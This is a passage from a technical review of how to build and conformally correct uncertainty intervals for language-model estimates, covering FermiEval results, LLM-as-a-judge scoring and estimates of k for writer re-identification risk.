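| Finance | 21% | 36% | 60% |
| Medicine | 60% | 71% | 79% |
| General knowledge | 67% | 76% | 82% |

Either different runs draw on much the same part of the full distribution, or the full distribution is wrong. The second possibility matters more, because the theorem only recovers the distribution the model would produce if it used everything it had learned. If that distribution is biased, as it may have been in Brenne and Meske's Amazon example, combining more stated intervals won't correct it.

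### Has anyone compared stated and resampled intervals directly?

None of these studies tests both stated intervals and intervals built from repeated answers on the same questions. Epstein and colleagues describe how they would build the resampled intervals for FermiEval, but they didn't run the experiment because so many samples would cost too much. Hobor and colleagues say they didn't test repeated queries, and Zheng and colleagues' comparison on k didn't include stated intervals.

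Another FermiEval experiment comes closest to resampling. When GPT-4o-mini has to answer with a single whole number, OpenAI's API can report the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens. Epstein and colleagues collected numbers from most to least probable until their total probability exceeded the target coverage, then used the lowest and highest as the ends of an interval. Since those probabilities determine how often each answer would appear at temperature 1, this approximates resampling the model without limit, though the model does no reasoning before it answers.

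| Target | Coverage, stated | Coverage, from probabilities | Interval score, stated | Interval score, from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.92 | 33.32 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.58 | 52.70 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.57 | 191.03 |

The intervals from probabilities contained the true value far more often and scored better at 95% and 99%. At 90% they scored worse despite their higher coverage. One reason could be that a single unlikely number can stretch the interval across many powers of ten.

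This result is encouraging for resampling, but it comes from one small model. Epstein and colleagues also describe using 500 training questions with known answers to choose a temperature for these probabilities. If the coverage figures include that step, some of the improvement came from the known answers rather than from the model's own spread.

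## How can an interval be widened to reach a chosen coverage?

If we know the answers to some similar questions, we can measure how far a method's intervals miss those answers and widen new intervals by that much. Split conformal correction is a standard way to do this. It works on intervals from any source, including full resampling, self-consistency and the model's own statements. It doesn't require a well-calibrated model or normally distributed errors, but it needs known answers, which are hard to get for a quantity like k.

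### The correction step by step

Epstein and colleagues describe the procedure for their FermiEval questions. For each calibration question, meaning one with a known answer, the software computes

score = the larger of (lower end − truth) and (truth − upper end).

For k, we take log₂ of the interval's ends and the true value before computing the score, so the score is in bits. Suppose an interval runs from 100 to 1,000. If the true k is 2,000, the score is 1, because it is one bit above the upper end. If the true k is 500, the score is −1, because it is inside the interval and one bit from the nearer end.

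Suppose nine texts with known k give these scores, in order:

−1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.1, 2.0, 4.5

Four of the scores are negative, so the original intervals contained the truth on four of the nine texts. To find the correction, the software multiplies the desired coverage by the number of scores plus one, and rounds up. For 80% coverage that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it takes the eighth score, 2.0 bits. It then moves both ends of every new interval outwards by 2.0 bits, dividing the lower end by four and multiplying the upper end by four. The interval from 464 to 1,736, which came from repeated answers to two questions, becomes about 116 to 6,946 (the unrounded upper end was 1,736.4). Its width grows from 1.9 to 5.9 bits.

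For 90% coverage, the software takes the ninth score, 4.5 bits, and the interval becomes about 20 to 39,300. For 95%, the formula gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but nine known answers give only nine scores, so only an infinitely wide interval can guarantee 95% coverage. A finite interval requires at least 19 known answers at 95% and at least 99 at 99%.

The correction can also narrow intervals. For 40% coverage, the software would take the fourth score, −0.1, and move both ends inwards by 0.1 bits.

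### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on the old and new questions being exchangeable. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this to mean that their joint distribution stays the same however we reorder them. If we draw ten posts at random from one collection and treat the last as new, the posts are exchangeable. They probably aren't if we calibrate on students' posts and then apply the correction to posts from pensioners.

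With nine old texts and one new one, the new score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, ignoring ties, so it has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest old score, 2.0. In that case, the true k is at most 2.0 bits outside the original interval, so the widened interval contains it. The same counting argument gave the chance that a range of five runs contains a sixth run, but here it applies to the true k instead of the model's next answer.

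The proof in *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) adds an infinite score to the existing ones. When there are too few known answers, the formula selects this infinite score, making the interval infinitely wide.

If no scores are tied, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of known answers. With nine known answers, a target of 85% requires using the ninth score, which gives 90% coverage.

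These percentages are averages over all the calibration sets we might have drawn, and a particular set of nine can be misleading. With an 80% target, there is about a one in five chance that the correction's real coverage on future texts is below 70%. With 500 known answers and a 90% target, the real coverage would usually be within three points of the target. When Sheng and colleagues increased the share of calibration data they used from a quarter to all of it, average coverage rose to about 90% and varied less.

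### Comparing two methods at the same coverage

Conformal correction allows a fair comparison between full resampling and self-consistency. We would correct both kinds of interval to, say, 90% coverage on the same texts and see which are narrower in bits. We should also report the interval score, since a method can reduce its average width by randomly giving some people useless intervals.

No one appears to have compared these two methods after correcting their intervals to the same coverage. Zheng and colleagues compared only uncorrected intervals, which averaged 11.0 bits wide for full resampling of BRANCH and 3.8 bits for self-consistency. The correction moves both ends, so it adds twice its own size to the width. Ignoring the floor of 1, full resampling would therefore be narrower only if its correction were more than 3.6 bits smaller than the one for self-consistency. The 66 Reddit posts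 would be enough for a rough first attempt, for example by holding out one post at a time and setting the correction from the other 65.

The floor of 1 complicates this because an interval that starts there can't miss on the low side, and lowering its lower end further has no effect. It is better to correct the two ends separately, allowing a 5% miss rate at each. If every full-resampling interval started at 1, this would raise all the lower ends to the same value, which would depend only on the smallest values of k in the calibration set. That value would be better justified than the floor, but it would also show that the lower end contains no information about the particular writer.

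*Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) uses a similar design for equations found with the help of language models. It compares constant-width intervals with intervals that widen where candidate equations disagree. Both have the same central prediction and the same kind of correction, so the comparison isolates the benefit of basing the width on disagreement.

For k, the constant-width interval to compare against would come from dividing and multiplying a single BRANCH estimate by the same number for every text. That number was five earlier, but here it would be set using the calibration texts. If neither resampling method beat this interval, the spread of the resampled estimates would not justify the extra runs.

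### What the correction did for stated intervals

Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals that three models stated on FermiEval, and coverage came close to the target at every level. The interval scores, where lower is better, also improved:

| Model | 90%, before and after | 95%, before and after | 99%, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.96 → 21.57 | 63.73 → 43.62 | 321.91 → 122.24 |
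| GPT-4o mini | 27.92 → 20.78 | 55.58 → 42.68 | 237.57 → 108.98 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 28.93 → 23.32 | 59.25 → 42.57 | 318.56 → 125.31 |

The improvement is largest at 99%, where the interval score multiplies each miss by 200. GPT-4o mini's score fell by 54%. Because the score includes the width, the corrected 99% intervals must average at most 109 powers of ten wide, but this limit is very loose, and Epstein and colleagues don't report the actual widths. If they calibrated on all 500 training questions, the 99% correction was the 496th of 500 ranked scores, so it depended on a few of the worst misses.

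Hobor and colleagues also brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset, after raw coverage of at most 44%. Instead of adding a fixed amount to each interval, they scaled it. They divided each calibration error by the width of the stated interval, found the appropriate ranked ratio q, and set the new interval to

estimate ± q × original width.

They report that q was typically between 2 and 5 and conclude that intervals "must be expanded 2–5×". But their formula places each bound q original widths from the estimate, which makes the new interval 2q times as wide. Unless their code used half the width, the intervals had to become 4 to 10 times as wide. For example, if a model estimates 20% with an interval from 18% to 22%, a q of 2 gives 12% to 28%, and a q of 5 gives 0% to 40%.

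The calibration sets were also small, with at most 30 known answers per group. With 19 to 38 answers, the formula for 95% coverage selects the largest ratio, so one very bad answer could determine the width of every corrected interval in its group. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration answers per group, but using the largest of 15 ratios guarantees only about 94% coverage.

Scaling has another drawback for intervals built from repeated runs. If five runs give the same wrong answer, the interval has zero width, and multiplying that width by any factor leaves it at zero. Widening the interval by a fixed number of bits avoids this problem.

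### Intervals for scores from language-model judges

Researchers often use a language model as a "judge" that rates texts from 1 to 5 in place of human raters. Conformal methods can turn the judge's rating into an interval for the human rating. On this scale, the interval can be at most 4 points wide.

Sheng and colleagues tested nine conformal methods on judges of summaries and of written reasoning, aiming for 90% coverage. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, did the same for judges that assess answers about images. The table shows results with R2CCP, a method that did well in both studies:

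| Study and judge | What the judge rated | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Factual consistency of summaries | 90.9% | 0.69 |
| Same | Fluency of summaries | 89.4% | 0.92 |
| Same | Relevance of summaries | 89.7% | 1.97 |
| Same | Coherence of summaries | 89.6% | 2.62 |
| Same | Reasoning, four datasets | 84.0–85.9% | 1.75–2.96 |
| Kumar and colleagues, LLaVA-Critic | Answers on 14 kinds of image task | 90.0% | 3.05 |
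| Same | Image captions | 89.9% | 0.68 |

Coverage is almost the same for captions and the other image tasks, but the intervals for the other tasks are 4.5 times as wide. At 3.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, they exclude very little. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference in width to the caption task being clearer and to captions having ratings from several people instead of one.

Sheng and colleagues suggest that coverage was lower on the reasoning datasets because each had only about 200 examples. That can't be the whole explanation, since the coverage guarantee holds on average even for small calibration sets. Some methods may have fitted a model to the same answers they then used for calibration, which would make the calibration errors too small. Rounding the interval's ends to valid ratings, outwards if necessary, recovered much of the missing coverage.

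Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used some of the same summaries but got very different widths. They corrected the judges' raw ratings directly and reported how many of the five possible ratings each prediction set contained. All 16 combinations of judge and criterion reached 90% coverage. But for fluency, GPT-4o mini's sets contained 4.99 ratings on average, so they ruled out almost no ratings. Gupta and Kumar concluded that the judges can't reliably grade fluency.

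The narrow fluency intervals in the table suggest that much of this width came from bias. Sheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's raw fluency ratings were off by 1.98 points on average, while the midpoints of the R2CCP intervals were off by only 0.49. R2CCP first learns how the judge's token probabilities relate to human ratings, which removes much of the bias before it builds the interval. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, though, so a method could get narrow intervals by predicting roughly the same high rating every time, and the result doesn't show that GPT-4o mini is a good judge of fluency.

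If a model always underestimates k by two bits, moving both ends outwards makes the interval two bits wider than necessary at the lower end. Correcting the bias first, or correcting the ends separately, would give a narrower interval with the same coverage.

Combining judges didn't help much. Liu averaged the intervals of three judges and then corrected the result again. For coherence, the single judges' R2CCP intervals were 2.62, 2.30 and 2.44 points wide, and the combined intervals were 2.44 points wide. With another conformal method, the combined intervals for one reasoning dataset had only 74% coverage, although the final correction should have guaranteed 90% on average. Kumar and colleagues also got wider intervals from all three of their judges than from the best one alone.

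### Correct on average, wrong where it matters

A correction can reach 90% coverage overall and fail badly on one kind of question. If 90% of posts have 95% coverage and the other 10% have 45%, overall coverage is 90%. In privacy applications, the second group could be posts by the writers who are easiest to identify.

*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) gives an example from the British electricity market. After correction, 90% intervals from a neural network contained the actual price about 91% of the time. When the price was above £150 per megawatt-hour, they contained it only 51% of the time, and when it was above £200, only 12%. The correction improved neither figure, because it widened every hour's interval by the same amount.

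The usual remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of question. Kumar and colleagues divided their image tasks into easy, medium and hard groups. Separate corrections made the intervals for easy tasks 17% narrower and raised coverage on hard tasks from 96.7% to 98.2%. Coverage on hard tasks was above the 90% target even before the change, so this experiment doesn't show that grouping can raise coverage that falls below the target.

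We also have to assign each new question to a group before we know its answer, so we could group posts by the number of details, the estimated k or the spread between runs, but not by their true k. Each group needs its own known answers, at least nine for 90% coverage and preferably many more.

### When the questions change

The guarantee no longer applies if new questions differ systematically from the calibration questions. For example, a correction learned from Reddit posts might not suit chatbot conversations. Zheng and colleagues found that changing BRANCH's dependencies affected it differently on these two kinds of text. Replacing the model, or even changing its prompt, can also change the errors so that an old correction no longer fits.

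If true answers keep arriving, the software can keep adjusting the interval width. In a common version of this approach, called online conformal prediction, each miss widens later intervals and each hit narrows them slightly. With a 90% target, a miss changes the width nine times as much as a hit, so the width tends to settle where one interval in ten misses. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies online correction to AI weather forecasts and reports much better calibration without worsening the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

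Weather forecasters can adjust their intervals because they learn the true temperature within days, but someone estimating k may never learn its true value. Even with regular updates, coverage may stay too low for groups of values that are hard to predict. On the electricity data, rolling recalibration raised coverage to only 55% for prices above £150 and 19% for those above £200.

### Where would the known answers come from?

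Kumar and colleagues note that the human ratings needed for calibration offset some of the savings from using an automatic judge. Calibration answers for k are even harder to get. When Zheng and colleagues searched the web for statistics to answer BRANCH's questions, GPT-4o found no evidence in the first ten results for 71% of the questions. Their human annotators often had to break a question into several searches.

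Their annotated texts could still serve as a calibration set, but the corrected intervals would cover the annotators' values at the chosen rate, and those values may differ from the true k. Any bias the annotators shared would carry over into the intervals. Calibrating on groups whose size is on record would avoid this problem, but such groups may not resemble the combinations of details that people mention in posts, so the questions might not be exchangeable.

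*Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require known answers. The method samples many answers from a model, measures how unusual each one is compared with the rest, and uses those measurements to set a threshold. In the paper's first experiment, coverage came close to the target on four question-answering datasets. But the calibration and test answers came from the same pool of samples, so the experiment measured coverage of the model's own answers. If the model is consistently wrong, the method can reach its target coverage without including the correct answer.

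### A cheaper alternative: token probabilities

FermiEval's log-probability method builds an interval from the probabilities of the model's 20 most likely first tokens. In its basic form, it needs only one query per question and no known answers. But with GPT-4o mini, conformal correction of the stated intervals gave better interval scores at every level. At 99%, for example, the corrected intervals scored 108.98 and those from token probabilities scored 191.03 (lower is better).

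Epstein and colleagues note that the cheaper method, which uses token probabilities, has no coverage guarantee and is sensitive to temperature and prompt length. They could use it only with GPT-4o mini, because the other two companies' APIs didn't provide enough token probabilities. The method also requires the answer to fit into a single token. This works for a power of ten, and for k we could ask the model for log₂(k) as a whole number.

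Anyone with calibration answers could also apply conformal correction to these intervals, but Epstein and colleagues don't report doing so. *Uncertainty aware LLM*, a review of more than 100 studies, suggests that repeated answers may be a better starting point than token probabilities. Conformal methods based on signals such as agreement between samples tended to have coverage closer to the target and smaller prediction sets.
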